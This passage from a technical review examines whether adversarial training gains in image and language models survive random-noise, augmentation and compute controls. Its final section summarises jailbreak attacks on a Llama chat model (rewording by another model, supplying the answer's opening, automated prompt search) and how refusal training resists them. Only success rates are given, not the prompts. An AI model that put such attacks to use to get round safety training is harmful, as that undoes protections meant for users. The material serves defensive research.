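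Size alone can't explain this pattern, because blending hurts even the 200-layer ResNet. Xie and colleagues suggest that architecture matters too. The two families also followed different training recipes, which could explain some of the difference.

Another of their experiments shows that a large network can benefit from adversarial examples without auxiliary layers. They trained on adversarial images alone for 175 epochs, then finished on clean images. Compared with ordinary training, this raised B7's accuracy by 0.3 points, to 84.8%, but lowered the smaller B3's by 0.2 points.

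Earlier attempts at blending on ImageNet had lowered clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues attribute their better results to stronger networks and a smaller perturbation budget, 4/255 instead of 16/255. When the attack was increased to seven steps at 6/255, AdvProp's accuracy on B7 rose slightly to 85.3%, while the blended network's fell to 85.0%. This supports their explanation, but changes of a tenth of a point are too small to rely on without repeated runs.

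The auxiliary layers contribute more on unusual images. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and other corruptions to test images, ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs that classifiers find hard, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures in images but keeps the shapes. These are the results for EfficientNet-B7:

| Training | ImageNet-C error score (lower is better) | ImageNet-A accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
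|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 59.4 | 37.7% | 21.8% |
| Blended, shared layers | 56.0 | 40.4% | 25.1% |
| AdvProp | 52.9 | 44.7% | 26.6% |

Blending gives about half of AdvProp's improvement on ImageNet-C, 39% on ImageNet-A and 69% on Stylized-ImageNet. The auxiliary layers add little to B7's accuracy on ordinary images, but they improve its results on these three sets.

A full four-cell comparison also needs a network with auxiliary layers but no adversarial examples. *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?* (Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk, 2020) reports something close to this on CIFAR-10, using RandAugment, which applies two or three randomly chosen colour and shape changes to each image. A small wide residual network trained on two RandAugment versions of every batch reached 95.8% clean accuracy, whether the two versions shared normalisation layers or each had its own.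 The extra layers therefore did not improve accuracy when both sets handled the same kind of image.

### AdvProp against AutoAugment

Adversarial examples are one way to augment a training set, so a developer needs to know whether they do better than methods that take less compute. Xie and colleagues trained each EfficientNet with AutoAugment, AdvProp, both, or neither (basic image processing only). The attack again has five steps at 4/255.

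| Network | Neither | AutoAugment only | AdvProp only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 76.8% | 77.3% | 77.1% | 77.1% | −0.5 |
| B3 | 81.0% | 81.7% | 81.4% | 81.8% | −0.3 |
| B4 | 82.6% | 83.0% | 82.9% | 83.3% | 0.0 |
| B5 | 83.2% | 83.7% | 84.0% | 84.3% | −0.2 |
| B7 | 84.0% | 84.5% | 84.9% | 85.2% | −0.2 |

AutoAugment adds about half a point of accuracy at almost every network size. AdvProp adds 0.2 to 0.4 points up to B4 and 0.8 or 0.9 on the larger networks. At most sizes, using both adds slightly less than the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that their benefits partly overlap. When AutoAugment is already in use, adding AdvProp changes accuracy by −0.2 points on B0, +0.1 on B3 and +0.7 on B7.

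The small networks do better with a weaker attack. With a one-step attack at 1/255, AdvProp reaches 77.6% on B0, which is 0.3 points above AutoAugment alone. But Xie and colleagues picked the best of four attack strengths for each network using the same images they used to report accuracy. On B0, accuracy ranged from 77.1% to 77.6% across the four strengths, a wider range than the 0.3-point gain. The choice matters less on B7, where all four strengths beat the baseline by at least half a point.

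Xie and colleagues also tried a third set of normalisation layers. The main set handled images without AutoAugment, one auxiliary set handled AutoAugment images, and the other handled adversarial images. Accuracy rose from 77.6% to 77.9% for B0 and stayed at 85.2% for B7. B0, the smaller network, seems to benefit from normalising any strongly altered images separately, whether or not an attack altered them.

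### Is the adversarial direction needed?

AdvProp might work because it trains the network on perturbed images, with the choice of perturbation mattering little. A random-noise control can test this. Goodfellow and colleagues ran one on handwritten digits, and Kurakin and colleagues later ran two on ImageNet. The first ImageNet control randomly moved every pixel value up or down by the full perturbation budget, and the second drew each change from a normal distribution truncated at that budget. The table compares these two controls with two single-step attacks that push the image towards a wrong class.

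| Perturbed training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| Random signs | 76.5% | 35.0% |
| Random normal noise | 76.6% | 34.4% |
| Attack towards a random class | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Attack towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 76.2% |

Random noise gave no protection against FGSM, so resisting this weak attack required perturbations in the adversarial direction. Neither kind of perturbation improved clean accuracy. The clean accuracies differ by at most half a point, and each has an uncertainty of about 0.4 points from testing on 50,000 images.

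Xie and colleagues cite these results as evidence that earlier attempts to add noise did not improve clean accuracy. But all of Kurakin and colleagues' networks used shared normalisation layers, which also kept adversarial examples from improving clean accuracy on many networks. AdvProp needs to be compared with random noise of the same size sent through auxiliary layers, but Xie and colleagues varied the attack instead. Removing the attack's random starting point or its limit on the size of the change altered accuracy by at most 0.1 points on the three networks they tried, but every version still followed the gradient.

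#### Random noise through auxiliary layers

Merchant and colleagues ran a version of the missing experiment on CIFAR-10. They sent images with flips, crops and Cutout through the main layers, and images altered in a different way through the auxiliary layers. Each result is an average of ten runs.

| Images in the auxiliary layers | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training with Cutout) | 94.9% |
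| Gaussian noise | 95.2% |
| Adversarial noise | 95.2% |
| AugMix | 95.7% |
| RandAugment | 96.3% |

Gaussian and adversarial noise gave the same accuracy, 0.3 points above Cutout alone. RandAugment raised accuracy by 1.4 points and AugMix by 0.8. These results don't suggest that the adversarial direction helps on this network, and ordinary augmentation works much better than either kind of noise.

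The two kinds of noise in this comparison differ in size. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, or about 51 brightness levels, while AdvProp's standard attacks change each value by at most 4 levels. A tiny adversarial change may therefore be as useful as a much larger random one, which would mean that the direction of a change matters when its size is fixed. The network was also small, and AdvProp helped large networks most.

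Merchant and colleagues report much larger benefits from auxiliary layers, 2.0 points for Gaussian noise and 0.5 for adversarial noise. But the baseline for those figures is a network with one set of layers trained only on the noisy images, so the gains include the effect of adding Cutout images. They measured the two effects separately for RandAugment. Adding Cutout images with shared layers raised accuracy from 95.8% to 96.1%, and using separate layers raised it to 96.3%. Separating only the batch statistics added nothing, which is consistent with what Rebuffi and colleagues later found, that the learned scales and offsets matter more.

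#### Random pyramids in vision transformers

The best random-noise control for clean accuracy comes from Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*. Vision transformers have no batch normalisation, so AdvProp's auxiliary layers don't apply to them. Herrmann and colleagues instead changed the shape of the perturbation. Theirs is a sum of three patterns:

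δ = 20 · δ₃₂ + 10 · δ₁₆ + δ₁

The pattern δ₃₂ has one value for each colour in every 32-by-32-pixel square, δ₁₆ has one for each 16-by-16 square, and δ₁ has one for each pixel. Each pattern is limited to 6/255 before multiplication, so the coarsest can change the brightness of a whole square by up to 120 levels, while the finest can change a single pixel by only 6. Herrmann and colleagues reasoned that large but coarse changes, like a change in lighting, leave the object recognisable.

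One study trained a transformer, ViT-B/16, on a blend of clean and perturbed ImageNet images. It compared per-pixel perturbations with pyramid perturbations, and random perturbations with adversarial ones. When trained without perturbations, the network had 79.92% clean accuracy.

| | Random | Adversarial | Effect of the adversarial direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel | 79.72% | 80.42% | +0.70 |
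| Pyramid | 80.06% | 81.71% | +1.65 |
| Effect of the pyramid | +0.34 | +1.29 | Interaction: +0.95 |

The random pyramid improves on the baseline by 0.14 points, about 8% of the adversarial pyramid's 1.79-point gain. The rest of the gain depends on the attack. The adversarial direction also helps more when the perturbation has the pyramid's structure, so neither the attack nor the structure alone explains the whole gain.

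When Herrmann and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks on larger images, the baseline reached 81.44% accuracy, the random pyramid 81.42% and the adversarial pyramid 83.26%. On ImageNet-C, random pyramids left the error score at 52.5, while adversarial ones lowered it to 45.0. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. The size of the perturbations might explain part of it, because PGD tends to push values to their limits, while noise drawn uniformly between the same limits would be half as large on average. A stricter control would move every value to its limit in a random direction.

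Whether adversarial pyramids improve clean accuracy also depends on how dropout is applied. Transformers often train with dropout, which switches off a random set of the network's units at each step. Herrmann and colleagues switch off the same units for a clean image and its adversarial version. When they used dropout only for the clean images, accuracy fell from 81.71% to 79.43%, below the baseline. A researcher who tried adversarial pyramids without matching the dropout could easily conclude that adversarial examples harm clean accuracy.

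#### One perturbation for every image

Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, replaced the separate attack on each image with one pyramid perturbation shared by the whole training set. They updated it during training, using gradients that the network already calculates. The shared perturbation caused far fewer errors during training than image-specific attacks did, but raised clean accuracy by about as much.

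Gains in clean accuracy therefore don't require an attack that is strong or tailored to each image. The shared perturbation still follows the gradient, so this result doesn't show that a random pyramid would do as well. Chiang and colleagues tested two other ingredients on their smaller transformer, ViT-S/16. Its accuracy was 79.85% without perturbations and 80.28% with the full method. Removing the clean images from training lowered it to 78.08%. Replacing the pyramid with an ordinary per-pixel perturbation gave between 79.64% and 79.81%, depending on the perturbation budget, which is slightly below the accuracy without perturbations.

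### How much the gain depends on augmentation

Chiang and colleagues tested both kinds of pyramid with weak augmentation, which used crops and flips, and with strong augmentation, which added RandAugment and some mixup.

| Training | Hours | Weak augmentation | Strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 12.7 | 72.90% | 79.85% |
| Separate pyramids, one step | 36.5 | 73.52% | 79.46% |
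| Separate pyramids, three steps | 61.8 | 74.68% | 80.19% |
| Separate pyramids, five steps | 88.9 | 74.18% | 80.10% |
| One shared pyramid | 26.6 | 74.57% | 80.28% |

Strong augmentation alone adds 6.95 points. The shared pyramid adds 1.67 points to weak augmentation but only 0.43 to strong augmentation, an interaction of −1.24. With weak augmentation, the largest gain, 1.97 points, came from a shared pyramid whose budget shrank during training. For a developer who already uses strong augmentation, no method adds as much as half a point (last column).

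This experiment added RandAugment and mixup together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Herrmann and colleagues tested mixup separately on the larger ViT-B/16. It raised clean accuracy from 72.82% to 77.75%, while CutMix raised it to 75.49%. Mixup's gain of 4.93 points is much larger than the 1.79 points that adversarial pyramids added to a stronger baseline, which combined RandAugment with dropout and a related method that skips random layers. But the two gains were measured from different baselines, and the same adversarial training might have added more to the plain network.

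Without adversarial examples, Chiang and colleagues' much smaller transformer nearly equalled that stronger baseline (79.85% against 79.92%). Herrmann and colleagues' baseline may therefore have had more room to improve, which could help explain why separate pyramids added 1.79 points in their experiments and at most 0.34 in Chiang and colleagues'. The difference in network size could also explain the gap.

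The strength of augmentation can determine whether adversarial training raises or lowers clean accuracy. On a very small transformer, Herrmann and colleagues found that per-pixel adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 63.58% to 64.66% with mild RandAugment but lowered it from 64.27% to 62.78% with stronger RandAugment. Pyramid adversarial training raised accuracy in both cases, by 1.91 points with mild RandAugment and 1.34 points with stronger RandAugment.

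### Does extra computation explain the gain?

AdvProp with a K-step attack needs K passes through the network to make each adversarial image, one to train on it, and one to train on the clean original. It therefore takes K + 2 times as much computation as ordinary training, or seven times as much with five steps. In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) tested AdvProp without this extra computation. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet for fewer epochs, so that the total computation matched that of ordinary training.

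| Training | Epochs | Relative cost | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 105 | 1 | 76.2% | 58.5 |
| AdvProp, five steps | 105 | 7 | 77.0% | 52.0 |
| AdvProp, five steps | 15 | 1 | 66.8% | 66.2 |
| AdvProp, one step | 105 | 3 | 77.5% | 54.3 |
| AdvProp, one step | 35 | 1 | 73.9% | 59.6 |
| Fast AdvProp | 87 | 1 | 76.5% | 56.4 |

Standard AdvProp is 9.4 points less accurate than ordinary training given the same amount of computation, so it isn't a good choice when that amount is fixed. This doesn't show that extra computation caused the original gain. The AdvProp network trained for only 15 epochs, and its accuracy reflects unfinished training more than the effect of adversarial examples. To test whether computation explains the gain, Mei and colleagues would have needed to train the clean baseline for longer, up to 735 epochs.

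Other results suggest that extra computation is not the main cause. One-step AdvProp uses less than half the compute of the five-step version and has higher clean accuracy. Merchant and colleagues doubled the number of images in each training step by adding a second RandAugment copy, but this did not raise accuracy. Herrmann and colleagues state that longer training did not improve their ViT-B/16 baseline. None of these experiments trained AdvProp's own baseline with seven times the compute, which would be the most direct test.

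Fast AdvProp reduces AdvProp's computation by turning only 20% of the images into adversarial examples, with a single attack step. It also trains the model on the gradient calculated during the attack, when those images contain only random noise. The noisy and adversarial images both go through the auxiliary layers, with equal weight. Dropping the adversarial images would give an easy random-noise control, with only noisy images in the auxiliary layers and slightly less computation.

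Fast AdvProp raised clean accuracy by only 0.3 points on the 50-layer and 152-layer networks and not at all on the 101-layer one. The gain on the 50-layer network depended on two adjustments, one to the weight of the perturbed images and one to the speed at which different layers learn. Without both, accuracy was 76.20%, the same as for ordinary training.

Mei and colleagues chose a 20% share of adversarial images after comparing several shares at equal total compute. Accuracy was 76.5% with 11% or 20% adversarial images, 76.0% with 33% and 75.4% with 50%. Since a larger share meant training for fewer epochs, this decline doesn't show that adversarial images themselves reduce accuracy.

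They also combined Fast AdvProp with mixup, applied only to the clean images. ImageNet-R, in the table below, consists of drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects.

| Training, 50-layer ResNet | Relative cost | ImageNet-C error score | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 1 | 58.5 | 36.3% |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 56.4 | 38.2% |
| Mixup | 1.7 | 53.4 | 41.0% |
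| Mixup and Fast AdvProp | 1.7 | 52.2 | 41.7% |
| AdvProp, five steps | 7 | 52.0 | 42.3% |

Mixup alone achieves 78% of full AdvProp's improvement on both test sets, with about a quarter of the computation. Fast AdvProp lowers the error score by 2.1 points without mixup, and by 1.2 points when added to mixup. The mixup runs lasted 180 epochs instead of 105, so longer training may account for some of their advantage. Even so, a paper that credits adversarial examples with better accuracy on unusual images should include a mixup baseline.

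### Common corruptions

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, compared many of these methods on an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They tuned the perturbation size separately for each noise-based or adversarial method. "Corrupted" is average accuracy on 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and several types of noise.

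| Training | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| Pure adversarial, 1/255 | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Pure adversarial, L2 budget of 0.1 | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| AdvProp | 94.7% | 82.9% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 86.6% |

AdvProp doesn't raise clean accuracy here. On corrupted images, it beats pure adversarial training at 1/255 by only 0.2 points, though it keeps 1.4 points more clean accuracy. The perturbation budget matters far more. At the usual 8/255, pure adversarial training gets 73.8% accuracy on corrupted images, slightly below ordinary training. Earlier papers that concluded adversarial training doesn't help with corruptions had tested published models trained at large budgets.

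Kireev and colleagues also varied the share of adversarial examples in training from 25% to 100%. Accuracy on corrupted images was similar at 75% and 100%, and lower at 25% and 50%. Blending in clean images therefore did not help adversarial training on this test, but it raised accuracy by 4.5 points for training with Gaussian noise.

Their explanation is that a network trained only on Gaussian noise adapts to one noise level. Its loss was lowest on images with nearly the same amount of noise as its training images, and higher on images with less or more. Keeping half the training images clean reduced this problem. Adversarial training did not have it, probably because its perturbations were so small.

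The difference in size also limits what we can conclude about direction from this comparison. The best adversarial budget was an L2 distance of 0.1, while the Gaussian perturbations had typical lengths of 2.8 when every image was noisy and 5.5 when half were. Random noise with a length of 0.1 would change a typical pixel value by less than half a brightness level, so a control that small would almost certainly do nothing. That result would show that adversarial perturbations are more effective for their size, but not that they are a better augmentation, because a developer can use larger random noise.

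Training with Gaussian noise has an unfair advantage in the table because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions. This training greatly improved accuracy on noisy images but lowered accuracy on the weather and digital corruptions. Adversarial training with the L2 budget improved average accuracy on all four groups of corruptions, so it generalises better than the overall score suggests.

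AugMix does better than AdvProp on both clean and corrupted images, without using an attack. On 100 ImageNet classes, it reached 86.7% accuracy on clean images and 52.3% on corrupted ones, compared with 86.3% and 48.4% for adversarial training with an L2 budget. Adding adversarial perturbations to AugMix can still improve accuracy on corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues combined it with a version of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's internal values. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on corrupted images from 86.6% to 88.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points.

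## The same controls in language models

When researchers fine-tune language models for ordinary tasks, random noise can raise accuracy about as much as adversarial perturbations do. In one safety-training experiment, training without any perturbation produced about three quarters of the reduction in successful attacks. Mixup seems to make text classifiers much more robust, but the evidence comes only from weak attacks. Most of these experiments used models from 2018 to 2024, so effect sizes may differ on current models.

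### What changes with text

An attacker can change a pixel slightly, but not a word. Researchers who want to perturb text do it in one of three places:

- **Words.** The attack replaces words with near-synonyms until the model changes its answer. Searching through the possible combinations is slow.
- **Embeddings.** A language model first turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. PGD can change these numbers directly, but the result usually matches no real word.
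- **Hidden layers.** Latent adversarial training perturbs the values that one layer of the network passes to the next.

The perturbation budget is also harder to define for words, because the only real rule is that the meaning should stay the same. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report in *Better Robustness by More Coverage* that one synonym attack on an ordinary classifier changed an average of 37% of the words in film reviews. Some of the altered reviews may no longer match their labels.

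Many text papers also test every model on one fixed set of adversarial examples. Si and colleagues made such a set by attacking a classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. That classifier got 1.84% of the set right. They retrained it with a different random seed and no defence, and the new classifier got 77.46% right. When they attacked the new classifier directly, its accuracy was 3.48%. A fixed set can therefore make a change of seed look like a strong defence.

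In safety training, the "clean" data are harmless requests that the model should still answer. Refusing them is the counterpart of losing accuracy on clean examples.

### Word attacks, embedding attacks and ordinary rewording

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compared seven training methods on BERT, a language model from 2018. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones in two datasets, MR and IMDB. The table shows five of the methods. Attack success is the average over four word-replacement attacks, and lower is better.

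| Training | Clean, MR | Clean, IMDB | Attack success, MR | Attack success, IMDB | Minutes, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.27% | 93.49% | 62.0% | 63.8% | 79 |
| Word attack, synonyms | 83.58% | 92.59% | 56.1% | 59.5% | 1,601 |
| Word attack, replacements from a language model | 83.90% | 92.70% | 57.2% | 49.2% | 1,494 |
| Back-translation | 84.96% | 93.44% | 56.5% | 41.6% | 211 |
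| Embedding attack, correct label | 86.59% | 93.80% | 60.5% | 66.2% | 158 |
| Embedding attack, consistent predictions | 86.49% | 93.24% | 61.5% | 71.4% | 163 |

Back-translation translates each review into another language and back, which rewords it without any attack. In Altinisik and colleagues' experiments, it was the most robust method on IMDB and came within half a point of the best on MR. It also kept more clean accuracy than the word attacks and took about an eighth as long as the synonym attack. These results don't support their conclusion that training on word attacks gives more robustness than ordinary augmentation. Much of the benefit of word attacks may come from training on the same review in different words. Replacing the same number of words with random synonyms would test this directly.

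Embedding attacks had the opposite effect. Training on them with the correct label raised clean accuracy on both datasets but made the IMDB classifier easier to attack on average. The change varied widely between attacks. One attack's success rate on IMDB fell from 59.5% to 43.0%, while another's rose from 80.6% to 94.7%.

The embedding methods also blend clean and perturbed text, and Altinisik and colleagues did not try random perturbations, so their experiment can't show whether the gain in clean accuracy requires adversarial perturbations.

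### Random noise in fine-tuning

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, replaced the attack with random noise. They started from SMART, a fine-tuning method whose loss resembles that of TRADES:

L(x, y) + β · max over x′ of [ KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) + KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) ) ]

SMART searches for the nearby embedding x′ that changes the model's prediction most. R3F drops the search and uses x′ = x + z, where z is random noise. According to the R3F paper, ordinary fine-tuning takes the equivalent of three forward passes per step, R3F four, and SMART at least six.

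They fine-tuned a large RoBERTa model on several standard tasks. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, in SST-2 whether a review is positive, and in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing. The CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies. FreeLB is another adversarial method.

| Fine-tuning | CoLA | SST-2 | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.0 | 96.4 | 92.2 |
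| Ordinary, with longer training and a corrected optimiser | 69.4 | 96.9 | 92.2 |
| FreeLB (adversarial) | 71.1 | 96.7 | 92.6 |
| SMART (adversarial) | 70.6 | 96.9 | 92.4 |
| R3F (random noise) | 71.2 | 97.0 | 92.4 |

On these three tasks, random noise kept all of SMART's gain over ordinary fine-tuning. It also kept all of FreeLB's gain on CoLA and SST-2, and half of it on QQP. The better ordinary fine-tuning recipe produced 1.4 of the 3.2 points that R3F gained on CoLA and 0.5 of the 0.6 points on SST-2.

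These are the best of ten runs for R3F, and the figures for SMART and FreeLB come from the papers that proposed them. On SST-2, R3F's median accuracy was 96.2%, below SMART (96.6%) and the better ordinary recipe (96.9%). On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, R3F's median was 91.10%, slightly above SMART (90.85%) and the better ordinary recipe (90.8%). Aghajanyan and colleagues also ran SMART on three tasks, where R3F had the higher median and maximum.

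*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) later treated the question as settled, using R3F as a baseline and leaving out SMART and FreeLB on the grounds that R3F had outperformed them. The evidence shows that an adversarial fine-tuning method should be compared with a random-noise baseline, but it doesn't show that noise always works as well.

The noise may not explain the gains either. Its standard deviation was only 0.00001, and the penalty shrinks roughly with the square of the perturbation. Training also used dropout. If dropout switched off different units in the two passes through the network, the predictions would differ even without noise, and the penalty would still have an effect. A run with the noise z set to 0 would show how much the noise adds.

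Aghajanyan and colleagues did not attack their models, so all these results are for clean accuracy. They differ from the result for vision transformers, where random perturbations produced almost none of the gain that adversarial ones did.

### Longer training as a control

Adversarial training also takes more computation, which could explain some of its gains. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) tested this while training BERT from scratch. Its method, ALUM, perturbs embeddings with a single attack step and penalises changes in the model's predictions. The model trained for a million steps, with ALUM used in the second half. One baseline also trained for a million steps, and another trained for 1.6 million, which took about as long as ALUM.

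SQuAD is a set of questions about short passages, and its F1 score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. AddSent adds a misleading sentence to each passage. HellaSwag and ANLI contain questions that their developers chose because models got them wrong.

| Test | Ordinary | Ordinary, longer | ALUM | Share of gain from longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 | 48% |
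| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 | 35% |
| MNLI (accuracy) | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 38% |
| AddSent (F1) | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 | 34% |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 | 18% |
| ANLI (accuracy) | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 | 15% |

Longer training explains between a third and a half of the gain on the ordinary tests, and less on HellaSwag and ANLI. For a large RoBERTa model already trained on far more text, another 100,000 steps of ordinary training raised MNLI accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.3%, while the same number of ALUM steps raised it to 90.9%.

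Computation therefore does not fully explain the gains. But Liu and colleagues did not run ALUM with random perturbations, and the R3F results suggest that this comparison could matter. The adversarial tests are also fixed sets of questions, not attacks on the model under test.

### Adversarial text and mixup together

Si and colleagues trained text classifiers with adversarial examples, mixup, both or neither. They made the adversarial examples once, by attacking an ordinary classifier, and added them to the clean training data. Since words can't be averaged, they applied mixup to the network's hidden layers, as Manifold Mixup does. Each mixture could combine two clean texts, two adversarial ones, or one of each.

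These results are for RoBERTa with the version of mixup that averages texts' summary vectors, one per text. AG News is a set of news articles in four classes. PWWS and TextFooler are attacks that replace words with synonyms, and Si and colleagues ran both anew against each classifier.

| Dataset and attack | Neither | Adversarial text only | Mixup only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
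| SST-2, PWWS | 28.39% | 25.26% | 31.52% | 41.85% | +13.46 |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 5.44% | 9.67% | 8.29% | 16.80% | +4.28 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 28.07% | 24.80% | 41.39% | 55.12% | +17.00 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 6.35% | 12.50% | 22.34% | 49.18% | +20.69 |
| AG News, PWWS | 47.50% | 66.97% | 45.13% | 70.00% | +5.40 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 25.53% | 44.61% | 22.63% | 51.32% | +9.61 |

In every row, combining mixup with adversarial text improves robustness by more than the sum of their separate effects. On IMDB under TextFooler, the separate gains add up to 22 points, but the two together gain 43. Mixup alone helps more than adversarial text alone on IMDB, but on AG News mixup slightly lowers robustness, while adversarial text raises it by 19 points. With BERT and the same version of mixup, the combined effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects in three of four comparisons on SST-2 and IMDB.

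The combination lowered RoBERTa's clean accuracy by at most 1.2 points on SST-2 and 0.9 on AG News, and left it unchanged on IMDB.

The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The IMDB test has only 488 reviews, and three ordinary RoBERTa classifiers that differed only in their random seed scored 16%, 17% and 27% under PWWS. Si and colleagues also tuned the amount of adversarial text and added the mixup loss to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it, so the amount of training data isn't fixed across the four cells.

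A bigger concern is that the attacks may be too weak. PWWS and TextFooler use the model's predictions but not its gradients, and they choose word replacements one at a time. Image classifiers trained with mixup also looked robust until researchers tested them with stronger attacks. A wider search through the possible synonyms might remove some of the gain reported for language models.

Standard adversarial training attacks the current model at every step, but moving closer to that approach weakened Si and colleagues' defence. When they made new adversarial examples in each pass through the data instead of using a fixed set, accuracy under PWWS on SST-2 fell from 41.85% to 28.78%, about the same as with no defence. They suggest that a classifier early in its training yields poor adversarial examples. The result means that their "adversarial text" works as a fixed addition to the training set,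 much like back-translation.

Mixup can also combine a text with its own adversarial version. *Adapters Mixup* (2024) notes that this becomes ordinary training at one extreme of the mixing weight and pure adversarial training at the other, just as blending does. Testing whether mixup does something that blending doesn't therefore requires weights in between.

### Five proportions in question answering

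The clearest comparison of mixing proportions for text is in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, by Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (January 2026). They fine-tuned ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter model, on mixtures of ordinary SQuAD questions and adversarial AddSent questions. The scores are exact matches with the correct answer. The last column is the calculated number of clean examples in each mixture, assuming it used all 1,779 adversarial training examples.

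| Clean / adversarial | Adversarial questions | Clean questions | Possible number of clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no adversarial examples | 53.99% | 78.16% | – |
| 90 / 10 | 64.78% | 63.54% | 16,011 |
| 80 / 20 | 66.57% | 62.85% | 7,116 |
| 70 / 30 | 50.90% | 50.19% | 4,151 |
| 60 / 40 | 47.02% | 48.82% | 2,669 |
| 50 / 50 | 45.62% | 44.87% | 1,779 |

The 80/20 mixture gave the best result on adversarial questions, and the 50/50 mixture did worse than the baseline on both kinds of question. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh think the decline happened because the model was too small to learn both.

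A shortage of data is at least as plausible an explanation. The paper doesn't give the total size of each mixture, but with a limited supply of adversarial examples, raising their share means using fewer clean ones. A model that learns from 1,779 clean questions instead of 16,011 would probably do worse on everything, which is the pattern in the table. Another experiment fits this explanation. Adding 715 new adversarial examples, a 40% increase, raised the 50/50 mixture's scores by 6.5 points on adversarial questions and 7.3 on clean ones.

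Training length also varied. The baseline model was trained for two passes through its data, and the models trained on mixtures for three. If the mixtures differed in size, those models also received different numbers of updates.

The sweep used only one model size. With the 80/20 mixture, ELECTRA-base (110 million parameters) rose from 68.90% to 88.43% on adversarial questions and from 85.46% to 89.97% on clean ones. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh say that this confirms 80/20 as the best proportion, but they didn't try any others on the larger model.

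The training and test questions may also overlap. The paper describes no separate set of AddSent questions for testing, and it reports 10,570 SQuAD questions in one training mixture, exactly the size of the SQuAD development set used to measure clean accuracy. If the questions do overlap, the scores are too high, and the large model may have gained most because it memorises more easily.

### Refusal training with and without perturbations

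Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Attackers try to get round this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make the model answer anyway. Adversarial versions of refusal training use a loss with two parts:

L_refuse(harmful request + δ) + L_harmless(harmless request)

The first part makes a refusal more likely and a harmful answer less likely, while the perturbation δ pushes the model towards the harmful answer. The second part keeps the model useful on harmless requests, which are left unperturbed. Setting δ = 0 gives ordinary refusal training on the same data, so comparing against it shows what the perturbations add.

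*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports this control on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight chat model. The full method perturbs the embeddings and four hidden layers. The figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded, except in the first two rows.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
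|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automated search, first method | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Automated search, second method | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
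| Long prompt combined with a search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Average of the six attacks | 19.6% | 6.0% | 1.8% |

Refusal training without perturbations accounts for 77% of the fall in average attack success. Someone who compared the full method only with the original model would have attributed the whole fall to the perturbations. Adding perturbations still cuts the remaining successes by more than two thirds. They help most when another model rewrites the request, because refusal training alone made that attack more successful.

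Needless refusals hardly increased, but the general knowledge score fell by 2.6 points. The older Llama 2 originally refused 2.4% of harmless requests, compared with 6.4% after ordinary refusal training and 3.8% with perturbations. The uncertainty in these rates is too large to say that perturbations reduced needless refusals.

The full version of refusal training also needs nine times as many passes through the network as the ordinary version. Training the ordinary version for longer would show whether the extra computation matters. The lowest success rates are also uncertain, because Sheshadri and colleagues used another language model to judge the answers and estimate that, for some attacks, most of the "successes" it counted were mistakes.

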